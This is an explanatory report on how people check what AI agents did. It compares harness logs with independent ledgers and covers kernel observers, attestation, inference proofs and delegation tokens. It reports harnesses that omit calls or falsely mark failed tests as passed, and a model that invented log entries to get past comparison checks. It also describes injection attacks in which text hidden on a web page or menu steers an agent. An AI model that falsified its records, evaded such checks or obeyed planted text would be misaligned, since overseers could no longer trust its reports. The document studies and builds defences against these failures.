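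SWE-agent had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the gaps are mostly requests that were never carried out. Such a gap would still matter if Dana's agent had asked for the payroll, been refused, and then looked for the salaries somewhere else. Among 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. The other four harnesses they tested were much more reliable, but a reader can't tell from a record alone whether it is misleading.

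### What readers could tell

For the main reading test, Claude Sonnet 5 attempted fourteen programming tasks twice in each of five harnesses. Eight of the tasks recreated failures from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. Three models then read the records of these 140 runs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both from outside the harness.

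Each model had to name the fault the agent addressed and quote its evidence. A program labelled each quotation by who wrote the quoted text. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words. This standard is generous because it includes tool outputs that only the harness recorded.

In a separate test, the models looked for tampering in 115 original records and a copy of each with one alteration, without being told which were which. Human volunteers did part of the same test, and the last row of the table gives their majority verdicts.

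| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The scores in the first column may be somewhat high, because people who regraded a sample of the answers were stricter than the model graders.

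All three models overrated their evidence, Gemini by 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations didn't appear in the material. Only 16% to 22% came from text written outside the harness, all from the two items the researchers had supplied. So a reader could usually work out what the fault was but had to trust the harness's account of how the agent dealt with it.

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged many originals. The gap between the shares of altered and original records it flagged was 43.5 points, the same as Claude's, so Gemini flagged records more readily but was not clearly better at telling them apart. Twenty people judged the same records, with three people judging each copy, and their majority verdicts caught fewer alterations than any of the models did. The alterations were made carefully, and a Claude model shown both versions side by side picked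 the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Cruder changes would probably be easier to catch.

Readers were especially bad at detecting missing entries. Dai and colleagues showed Claude and DeepSeek the false aider records, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Claude objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and to 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to the honest records more often (11 of 14) than to those with a missing reply (8 of 14).

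Both models did much better with the invented sentence about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. So a reviewer who asks a model for a summary may get a false statement that the model would have doubted if asked to check.

### Comparing the records in both directions

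Dai and colleagues built a second record, which they call a ledger, at two points that a harness can't avoid. It has to send text to the model, and it has to act on files and programs. The comparison works like this:

1. A gateway between the harness and the model records every request and every reply.
2. A separate program records every process the agent starts and every file it changes.
3. Both write to a ledger outside the harness's control. Its rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest row.
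4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
5. An omission check looks for each unit of the ledger's model traffic in the harness's record. If a unit is missing, the harness left it out.
6. A false-entry check looks for each unit of the harness's record in the ledger. If there is no match, the harness may have invented or altered the unit.

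Suppose Dana's harness had replaced the payroll file's name with `suppliers_2025.csv`. A simplified comparison would look like this:

| Ledger | Harness's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `list_files` on `finance` | `list_files` on `finance` | Match |
| `read_file` on `payroll_2025.csv` | – | Missing from the record |
| – | `read_file` on `suppliers_2025.csv` | Not in the ledger |
| `read_file` on `invoices_2025.csv` | `read_file` on `invoices_2025.csv` | Match |
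| `send_email` to Tom | `send_email` to Tom | Match |

A reviewer would need to investigate only the two lines without a match. If the harness had simply deleted the payroll call, the omission check alone would have found it.

The program compares text without judging what it means. This mattered because adding the ledger to what the models read didn't help them name the fault. Their scores on the main runs changed by about two points or less. Dai and colleagues didn't ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so models may be more useful for that.

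An honest record can also contain text that the ledger lacks, such as a harness's note that it didn't carry out an action. The false-entry check needs exemptions for such text, and these exemptions differ from one harness to another. The check produces false alarms if there are too few exemptions and could miss a real falsehood if they are too broad.

### How many alterations the checks found

The two checks caught all 28 of the false aider records that had passed the hash-chain test. The researchers then tried them on new records, one at a time, as an auditor would:

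| Runs | Omissions found | Invented entries found | Changed entries found | Total | Unaltered records with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

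The single false alarm in the first row makes the checks look better than they were, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the false-entry check flagged 37 of the 115. Most of those alarms had the same harmless cause. The run's last tool output was never sent back to the model, so the gateway had no copy of it.

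The second row is stronger evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before those runs. The lack of false alarms wasn't simply due to lenient rules, since the false-entry check flagged all 199 unaltered records when the researchers compared them with the ledger from a different task. But finding no false alarms in 84 records is still consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, and possibly more, because the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks.

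The last column covers only the false-entry check. The omission check reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records in the second row, all because SWE-agent dropped calls. In the later runs, the omission check flagged 6 of 28 records from a harness called cline, which stores long files in shortened form. These are real differences, but a reviewer has to decide whether they matter.

The last row depends partly on a correction. The script that the researchers had chosen in advance couldn't properly read the database kept by one harness, opencode, and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. It found all 8 after they changed how it read the database. Without that change, the total would be 47 of 56.

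A model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 invented entries past the original check. A repaired version of the check stopped all 50 entries that the model invented in a second round, but it raised a few more false alarms.

### What the ledger misses

A ledger of model traffic alone can't reveal when a harness gives the model and the reviewer the same false information. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the gateway's copy contained the false result too. But the program watching the computer had recorded the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had one, and there were no false alarms in 14 runs with accurate reports.

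Sometimes the ledger has only a tool's exit code, which is less informative than the full output. This can happen when a run stops as soon as the tool returns its result, because that result never goes back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the second row of the table changed this kind of output.

The ledger also recorded which files changed, but not which files the agent only read. It would still show Dana's agent opening the payroll with `read_file`, because the request and the salaries would both pass through the gateway. If the agent had instead run a script that read the whole folder and printed one total, the ledger would show that the script ran but might not show which files it opened.

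Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. Someone who controls both the harness and the ledger could rewrite them to match, and comparing them would reveal no discrepancy. The model provider's own copy of each call can reveal the rewriting. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls.

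The tests covered five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, and no run lasted more than seven minutes. Longer runs would give a harness more opportunities to shorten, merge or reorganise its record, so they might need more exemptions and might also benefit more from a second record. In two aider runs, the harness's record lacked a compaction summary that the model had written, but the gateway had kept it.

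### Earlier systems for computers that don't trust each other

The idea of having each party keep its own record is much older than AI agents. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for networks of computers run by different organisations. If Dana's harness and her email service both used it, sending the email would work roughly like this:

1. The harness logs the email and attaches a signed hash that covers its log up to that entry.
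2. The email service checks the signature, logs the email's arrival and returns a signed hash of its own log.
3. Each side now holds proof that the other logged the email.

If the harness later produced a log without the email, that log wouldn't match the signed hash held by the email service. Other computers, called witnesses, collect the signed hashes and check that nobody is keeping two versions of a log. The witnesses also feed the logged inputs to a clean copy of the software and compare its outputs with those in the log.

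That last check requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually don't. A witness might still be able to feed the model's recorded replies into a clean copy of the harness and see whether the harness makes the same tool calls.

PeerReview detects only misbehaviour that affects a message to an honest participant. Two dishonest computers can hide what they send each other, and nobody can tell from a log whether a weather station reported the true wind speed. A computer that ignores a message comes under suspicion, but the others can't prove misconduct because the network may be slow.

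Witnesses also have to be independent of one another. If a tenth of the computers are faulty, the chance that three randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty is about one in a thousand, but three witnesses controlled by the same person give no more protection than one. Guaranteeing that every detectable fault is found creates so much traffic that the system is practical only up to a few hundred computers. It can grow much larger if a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable.

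Three years later, *Accountable Virtual Machines*, by Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, put the recorder beneath the software, in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. The virtual machine keeps evidence that lets an auditor check whether the software inside it behaved as intended, and the software needs no changes. In a talk on the work, Haeberlen (2010) gives the example of cheating in an online game. A player wants evidence that would convince a third party, although possibly neither player understands how the game's software works. Reviewers of an agent are in a similar position when the harness's source code is private.

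### Observers in the operating system

An operator can also place a recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files or use the network. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder of this kind for agents, which logs events such as opening a file, starting a program or making a network connection. The recorder also copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where they are unencrypted.

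AgentSight links what the model wrote to what the computer did. It looks for events in programs started by the agent, events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and filenames or commands that appear in both the reply and the events. It also tracks file openings, so it could show which files a script read. In one case study, instructions hidden on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events from that run into 37, and a second model identified them as an attack.

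Links based on timing and matching names can connect unrelated events, so they are weaker evidence than the events themselves. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the system with three case studies and don't measure how often it makes a wrong link or misses an attack. They also don't compare its account with the harness's own record, although a reviewer could.

The AgentSight paper describes the points that the tool monitors as tamper-proof. That may be true for an agent with limited permissions, but an administrator of the same computer could switch AgentSight off or edit its output. AgentSight also can't record what happens on someone else's computer. On Dana's laptop, it could show a connection to the email service, but not whether the service delivered the email.

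### Cost and privacy

Dai and colleagues' gateway typically added about one millisecond to a model call. The ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but their prototype stored 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the prototype kept the rewritten copies. Storage would grow much faster than the run itself, so for a run lasting days, an operator should store only the changes.

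AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with and without it, and model response times vary, so these figures are approximate.

The continuing work may be a bigger burden than the computing. Someone has to write a rule of 15 to 26 lines for each record format, plus its exemptions, and probably revise them when a harness changes how it saves its record. An operator with one or two harnesses could manage this more easily than an auditor with dozens.

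A second record also creates a second copy of any sensitive data it captures. When Dana's agent opens the payroll, the gateway stores fourteen people's salaries. An observer that copies unencrypted messages may collect passwords, and PeerReview's witnesses need enough of a log to replay it. The operator should restrict who can read the second record and delete it on a schedule, as it should with the agent's reasoning.

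A second writer could keep hashes of the units instead of their text. A reviewer could still find exact matches, but a harness that changed even the spacing of a tool output would cause a false alarm. Someone could also guess predictable contents from a plain hash. Dai and colleagues stored the text itself, so they didn't measure how well hashes alone would work.

### Who could keep the second record

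Several parties already hold part of what a reviewer of Dana's run would need:

| Second writer | What it could record | What it would miss | Who could still alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway run by the charity | Every request to the model and every reply | Anything that never reaches the model | The charity |
| An observer in the laptop's operating system | Files opened, programs started and connections made | What happens on other computers | The laptop's administrator |
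| The model provider | The model calls it receives | Everything outside those calls | The provider |
| The email service or file server | The email sent, or the payroll file opened | The rest of the run | Whoever runs that service |

A gateway is probably the easiest to add, because the charity only has to route the harness's model calls through it. It protects Dana from a faulty harness, but the trustees would still have to trust the charity's staff. It works only if the harness has no other way to reach a model. Dai and colleagues blocked every other connection, and none got through in the 84 runs of their main GPT-5.5 test.

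The model provider is independent of the charity but may not be independent of the harness. Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, and OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and Codex. In a dispute over a fault in one of those harnesses, the provider's copy would come from the company that wrote the harness. The copy would still help show whether a customer had edited the record.

The counterparty to an action, meaning the person or system on the other side, can often provide the most direct evidence of it. The file server can show that someone using the agent's account opened the payroll, and Tom has the email in his inbox. But a counterparty has evidence only of its own dealings with the agent, and a file server run by the charity is no more independent than the charity's gateway.

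For most of the charity's purposes, the gateway and the file server's access log would be enough. If the trustees also want protection against the staff, they could have the accountant get the provider's copies directly. The accountant should collect them routinely instead of waiting for a complaint, since a provider may not keep them for long. Dai and colleagues retrieved their copies within 24 hours.

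## Can anyone prove which model acted, and on whose authority?

A provider's copy of a model call can confirm what text went in and out, but the model's name on that copy is only the provider's word. Suppose Dana asks her agent to order lunch for the charity's open day, and Harlow Catering receives an order with a valid digital signature. Harlow might conclude three things:

- the charity's agent sent the order, because its key made the signature
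- a particular model, running in particular software, decided on the order
- Dana authorised the purchase

On its own, the signature shows only that some program or person able to use the agent's private key signed this exact order.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of best practices, forbids giving the model access to the agent's credentials, because planted text could trick the model into disclosing them. The harness or a separate program therefore has to sign for the model, and the signature would look the same if the operator had swapped in a cheaper model. The draft also warns against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. Anyone with a copy of a key can use it, and the key doesn't show who did.

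### What software a machine loaded

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it has loaded. A typical design works like this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. A security chip combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
2. A verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a private key that it keeps inside.
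4. The verifier checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved software.

The chip builds the measurement much as a logging program builds a hash chain, so any change to the software or its loading order changes the result:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(next piece of software))

But a model's weights are usually a data file, so the measurement covers them only if the program that loads them also hashes them. If that program accepts any weights file, a valid attestation identifies the program but not the model.

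The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and trust that the chip can keep its key secret from the machine's owner. Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel processors in 2018, and anyone with such a key can sign false measurements. The verifier also needs a reliable source for the expected hash, so someone has to inspect the approved software, build it and publish its hash. Even then, a bug in the approved software is present in every approved copy, and an attacker who exploits it after the software loads may leave the measurement unchanged.

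An operator could also attest one machine and answer from another. To prevent this, the measured software can create a new signing key and include the public half in the attestation. A reply signed with that key then comes from the measured software. The attestation still wouldn't cover Dana's harness, which runs on her laptop while the model runs in a data centre, so the harness would need its own.

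An agent's valid credential doesn't prove to Harlow that any of this happened. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues lets the system that issues credentials consider hardware evidence and software measurements, but that system may also rely on the operator's assertions, and the draft requires no particular check. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* lists the drafts of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. As of June 2026, the group had not adopted any of the individual drafts that propose carrying attestation evidence in identity tokens.

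### Proving the calculation

With a zero-knowledge proof, a verifier can check the calculation without trusting the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the stated input produces that answer. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights.

*NanoZK* (2026) shows how a provider can prove a model's calculation one layer at a time. The provider runs the model once, publishes a hash of the activations entering and leaving each layer, and then proves separately that each layer turned its input into its output. Because each layer's output hash is the next layer's input hash, the proofs together cover the whole calculation, and separate machines can produce them at the same time. Each layer's proof takes a few kilobytes. The verifier also checks the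 commitment against the announced identity of the model. Someone has to vouch for the link between the two, since the proof would be just as valid for a model nobody had tested.

Producing the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an established system, against a lighter method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, gives more recent timings for proving one pass over 512 tokens.

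| System | Model size | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds | 183 kB |
| zkLLMPoT | just over 1 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | – | – |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | – | – |
| Lighter method | compared with zkLLM at 7 billion | milliseconds | 0.012 seconds | 3.4 MB |

The lighter method uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate value, then reveals only the values on one path through the network. This makes it fast, but it could miss a fault elsewhere, so it probably gives a weaker guarantee than a proof of the whole calculation.

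*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate multiplies the time for one pass by the number of tokens. It may be too pessimistic, because a single pass can cover all the tokens of a finished text, as in zkLLMPoT's 512-token test.

Proving long runs still takes too long to be practical. At the rate measured for the 13-billion-parameter model, proving the 13 million tokens of the research run that Transect condensed would take about 38 days. The real time would be longer, because the step that needs the most computation compares every token with the others, and that computation grows with the square of the text's length. None of these timings comes from a leading commercial model.

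### Running the model again

A verifier with a trusted copy of the model could simply repeat the calculation and compare the answers. The trouble is that an honest repetition often gives a different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A model does billions of such additions, in an order that can depend on the type of chip and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B was set to always choose the most likely token, yet produced 80 different outputs when given the same input 1,000 times. An operator can remove this variation by keeping the hardware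 the same and using software that always adds in the same order, but many providers use a mix of chips and software.

*DiFR* measures how far the provider's tokens are from what the verifier would have chosen. Models usually add random noise when they pick a token. If both sides start from the same seed, a number that determines the noise, they should make nearly the same choices. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy in one pass, which is typically faster than generating the answer. It then calculates for each token:

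gap = noisy score of the verifier's choice − noisy score of the provider's token

Suppose the verifier's copy scores "Harlow" at 9.1, "the" at 9.0 and "payroll" at 4.0. If the provider's text has "the", the gap below the top score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 5.1 for "payroll" would be much harder to explain. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

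Karvonen and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. The method detected 4-bit quantisation, which saves money by storing weights less precisely, with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Storing intermediate results less precisely is a subtler change, and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. These scores count only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. An honest provider tested once a day at the 1% limit would still be falsely flagged three or four times a year.

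The results were weaker when the researchers pooled honest runs from different hardware. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version could no longer detect the smallest faults, such as a slight increase in randomness. Matching the verifier's hardware to the provider's and giving more weight to rare large gaps each solved this. One honest program differed from the others about as much as the subtler saving did, so the researchers left it out of the main results. A customer and a provider would have to agree beforehand which differences count as honest.

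Fingerprints of the model's activations need fewer tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 105 megabytes for a 13-million-token run. It reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision it tested, with no false alarms. It also reports that checking takes less time than the original run. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails on small changes such as quantisation, so its perfect score probably doesn't extend to all small changes. A classifier trained on the same fingerprints did much better. Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, and in the hardest comparison it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

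A matching fingerprint shows that the model would have these activations when reading this text, but not that it wrote the text. Comparing tokens under a shared seed can help establish whether the model wrote it.

These checks suit faults that affect a provider's whole service. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Checking a random sample of replies would probably reveal a fault like that. A single short tool call, such as the one that opened the payroll, is harder to verify because a slightly altered model usually picks the same tokens as the original. The verifier also needs the weights, so only the developer or an auditor with access to them could run the test on Claude or GPT.

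### Granting authority to an agent

None of those methods identifies the person behind an action. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose doing this with three signed tokens, here meaning small digital documents and not fragments of text:

- A user ID token identifies Dana. The service that handles her login, called an identity provider, signs it.
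- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits, such as being unable to watch video.
- A delegation token, signed by Dana, authorises that agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, and should state when it expires or where a service can check whether she has revoked it.

The delegation token can also limit what the agent is allowed to do. South and colleagues recommend limiting which resources an agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce such rules exactly. If Dana's agent had permission to read the invoices but not the payroll, the file server would have refused the payroll call, whatever the model's reason. Limits on tasks are harder to write as fixed rules. Plain-language instructions such as "don't open sensitive files" are easy to write, but a model may misread them, so South and colleagues would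 not rely on them alone. They suggest having a model translate the user's wishes into precise rules for the user to review.

Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, build on the same login standards. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which can be one product or several working together. The WIMSE working group adopted their draft and, by 9 September 2026, had replaced it with a working-group draft named after AIMS. The new draft can still change.

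In the July 2026 version, every agent has one identifier and a credential that ties it to a key. Before acting for Dana, the agent must get permission, called a grant, from an authorization server. Dana logs in and approves the request, and the agent then proves its identity to collect an access token. The token names both Dana and the agent and typically states the scope of the permission. The service holding the files or taking the order checks the token before letting the agent proceed.

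Credentials must expire and should be short-lived, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. If Dana cancels the permission early, the server can notify the services involved, and those that receive the notice must stop accepting the permission without undue delay. The system must also keep a log that shows tampering. Each entry records at least the agent, the person it acted for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time, along with any risk assessment or revocation. These entries would let a reviewer trace the agent's authority, but they don't have to include what the agent had read.

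AIMS does not specify how an instruction such as "order lunch for the open day" becomes a spending limit and a list of suppliers. A mistake at that stage would produce a grant that is too broad but correctly signed.

### One purchase through two agents

A purchase that combined these proposals might work like this:

1. On Monday, Dana approves a grant that lets her agent spend up to £600 on catering until 5 p.m. on Friday.
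2. Her agent passes part of that authority to a purchasing agent run by another company. The second agent may spend up to £550 at Harlow until noon on Thursday.
3. The purchasing agent orders 40 lunches for £520, signs the order and attaches the earlier credentials.
4. Harlow checks every signature, confirms that each credential refers to the one before it, and applies the tightest limits.

| Signed item | Who signs it | What Harlow can check | What Harlow still can't tell |
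|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's ID token | The charity's identity provider | The provider vouches for Dana's account | Whether someone else was using the account |
| Agent ID token | The identity provider | Which agent Dana registered | Which model it used for this order |
| Dana's delegation | Dana | £600 for catering, until Friday | Whether she understood the terms |
| The handoff | Dana's agent | £550 at Harlow, until Thursday | Why the agent chose Harlow |
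| The order | The purchasing agent | 40 lunches for £520, unaltered | Whether the charity needs 40 lunches |

Harlow would reject an order for £580, although Dana's grant would cover it. If the handoff had said £700, Harlow should still apply Dana's limit of £600. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls this narrowing "attenuation" and notes that cryptography can prevent a later agent from expanding the permissions it received.

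Several payment systems already address parts of this problem. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate and links it by hash to the transaction's contents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol identifies agents to sellers, but identifying an agent does not establish what its user allowed.

Valid signatures can't stop the purchasing agent from using the same permission twice. It could send one £520 order to Harlow on Tuesday and another on Wednesday, each below the limit. Harlow might notice, but if the grant had allowed any caterer, two different sellers would each see one acceptable order. *Provable Authority* proposes a central check that reserves the money against both the per-purchase and total limits, then issues a credential that works only once.

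Revoking the order's authority is also harder with two agents. If Dana revokes her grant on Wednesday, Harlow can't tell from the signatures, which remain mathematically valid. It has to check with the authorization server, subscribe to its notices or wait for the credential to expire. The purchasing agent may also be working for one of the trustees under a separate grant. One scheme in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* cancels only Dana's link and keeps the agent's access as long as another valid chain of permission remains.

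Delegation chains that cross company boundaries are the least settled part of proving authority. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) argues that existing tokens suit a single organisation and a few handoffs, but don't adequately limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual draft from Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

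### The right model, authorised and wrong

Suppose Harlow could confirm the software on both agents' machines through attestation, confirm the model's calculations with a proof, and confirm that every credential is valid. The charity could still get the wrong number of lunches. Dana's agent took the number 40 from last year's guest list, which was in the events folder, but only 14 people are coming this year. The charity has spent £338 on 26 extra lunches at £13 each. The proof would show that the model correctly processed the text it received, including the wrong number.

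The false information might also be deliberate. Someone could add text to a menu on a website instructing any agent that reads it to choose the most expensive option. Permissions limit the damage, because the purchasing agent can't spend more than £550 or open the charity's payroll. In a comment to the working group, *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, Bu (2026) argues that a separate component that holds the credentials can enforce narrow rules even if planted text has misled the model. A system can also track an agent's earlier actions and refuse dangerous combinations, such as reading the payroll and then sending an email outside the charity. But none of these limits would stop an order for the expensive menu at £540.

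Asking Dana to confirm the purchase would help only if she had the right information and paid attention to it. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires her approval to go through the authorization server, for example as a notification on her phone, rather than through a "yes" button in the agent's own window. This is better evidence that Dana approved something. But if the phone showed only "Harlow Catering, £520", she couldn't have noticed the 40 lunches.

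South and colleagues warn about prompt fatigue, where people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. They recommend fixed rules for routine actions and approval requests for rare or sensitive ones, though it can be hard to decide in advance which those are. The log should keep the exact text shown to Dana, as Agent Flight Recorder's approval field does, so that a reviewer can later tell whether she overlooked the number or was never shown it.

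### Where an input came from

Content provenance is information about where a file came from and how it has changed. Typically, the person or program that creates the file signs its hash together with details such as the author, the date and the software used. Anyone who later edits the file can add a signed entry describing the change.

The signer can still be wrong or dishonest. If Tom signed the guest list, a valid signature shows that the agent read Tom's list unaltered, but not that the people on it are coming. An unsigned file may be accurate, and its provenance information may have been lost when someone copied it. South and colleagues consider provenance measures alone too limited to make agents accountable.

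Provenance is more useful when the log links it to a decision. If the record of the order includes the hash of the guest list, a reviewer can find the exact file the agent used and ask Tom about it. If the agent or Dana had checked the signing date before ordering lunch in 2026, they might have questioned a list signed in May 2025 and avoided the mistake.

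## What would it take to check a claim about an agent, and do the rules require it?

Harlow Catering had one order to check, but organisations that run agents often make much broader claims, such as "a person approves every external email". A reviewer can't test that claim as worded because it doesn't specify which emails it covers, what counts as approval or which records would show whether it is true.

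Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The method comes from professional auditing, where an auditor checks that suitable criteria exist and evidence can be obtained before accepting the job. Zhao leaves out other parts of an auditor's work, such as deciding how large an error must be to matter and how many items to sample.

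### Rewriting the statement

In Zhao's example, a firm's agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. Under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, every email sent outside the firm with an attachment must fall within a grant from the authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email was sent.

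The firm's statement then becomes: "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met P-7, version 3." Three records bear on it:

| Record | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent's own software | What the agent reports sending |
| Grant log | The authorization server, run by the identity team | What people approved, for which recipient and attachment |
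| Delivery log | The mail gateway, run by the IT department | Which emails left the firm, with hashes the gateway calculated itself |

The new claim is much narrower than the old one. One approval can now cover a batch of documents for the same recipient, and the claim doesn't cover emails without attachments, so P-7 wouldn't apply if the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email. A customer who had read only the original sentence might not expect this, which is a good reason to publish the rewritten version.

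The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers and that each one complied with the policy. It is contradicted if the records show that at least one of those emails broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the reviewer names the missing record.

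### Five states of the evidence

Zhao made up the records in this case for teaching, and no agent ran. Each state gives the reviewer different evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and a user approved the grant four seconds before delivery | That email complied |
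| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, but the complete grant log holds no matching grant | That email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's entry for one email names no grant, and the firm lost that hour of the grant log while moving its storage | That email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth | The fourth email undecidable |

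The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March. In state B, the reviewer has matched one email, but would have to match every other delivery in the same way to support the claim.

In state C, the user may well have meant to send the email. The verdict means only that nobody obtained the grant that P-7 requires. In state D, the grant may have been recorded in the hour of the log that was lost, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

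The agent may have sent the fourth email in state E by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

States C and E are more alike than their verdicts imply. In both, an email without a grant left the firm. The reviewer can attribute the email in state C to the agent because the agent's log lists it. If the operator had left out that entry, the email would look like the fourth one in state E, and the March claim would be undecidable instead of contradicted. The firm would then get a milder verdict by keeping worse records. Recording at the gateway which program sent each email, as Zhao recommends, would remove that advantage.

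State D creates a similar incentive, since a firm with a damaging log would benefit from losing it. Zhao leaves open whether a silent record should ever count as a violation. A customer could settle this by contract, for instance by treating any delivery without a matching grant as unapproved unless the firm can show otherwise. That would sometimes be unfair to an honest firm whose disk failed, but the firm is better placed than the customer to keep backups.

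### Why the agent's log can't support the claim

Suppose the reviewer has only the agent's log. It lists two emails, each with a valid grant. Zhao's central argument then runs as follows:

1. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two emails, and the claim is true.
2. In another, the agent also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log, so the claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both.
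4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. A sound rule, meaning one that never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted", therefore has to answer "undecidable".

Signing, chaining or anchoring the log doesn't help, because its entries are the same in both histories.

The same applies to approvals. If the agent's log is the only evidence that a person approved a particular recipient and attachment, the log could be identical even if nobody had approved them.

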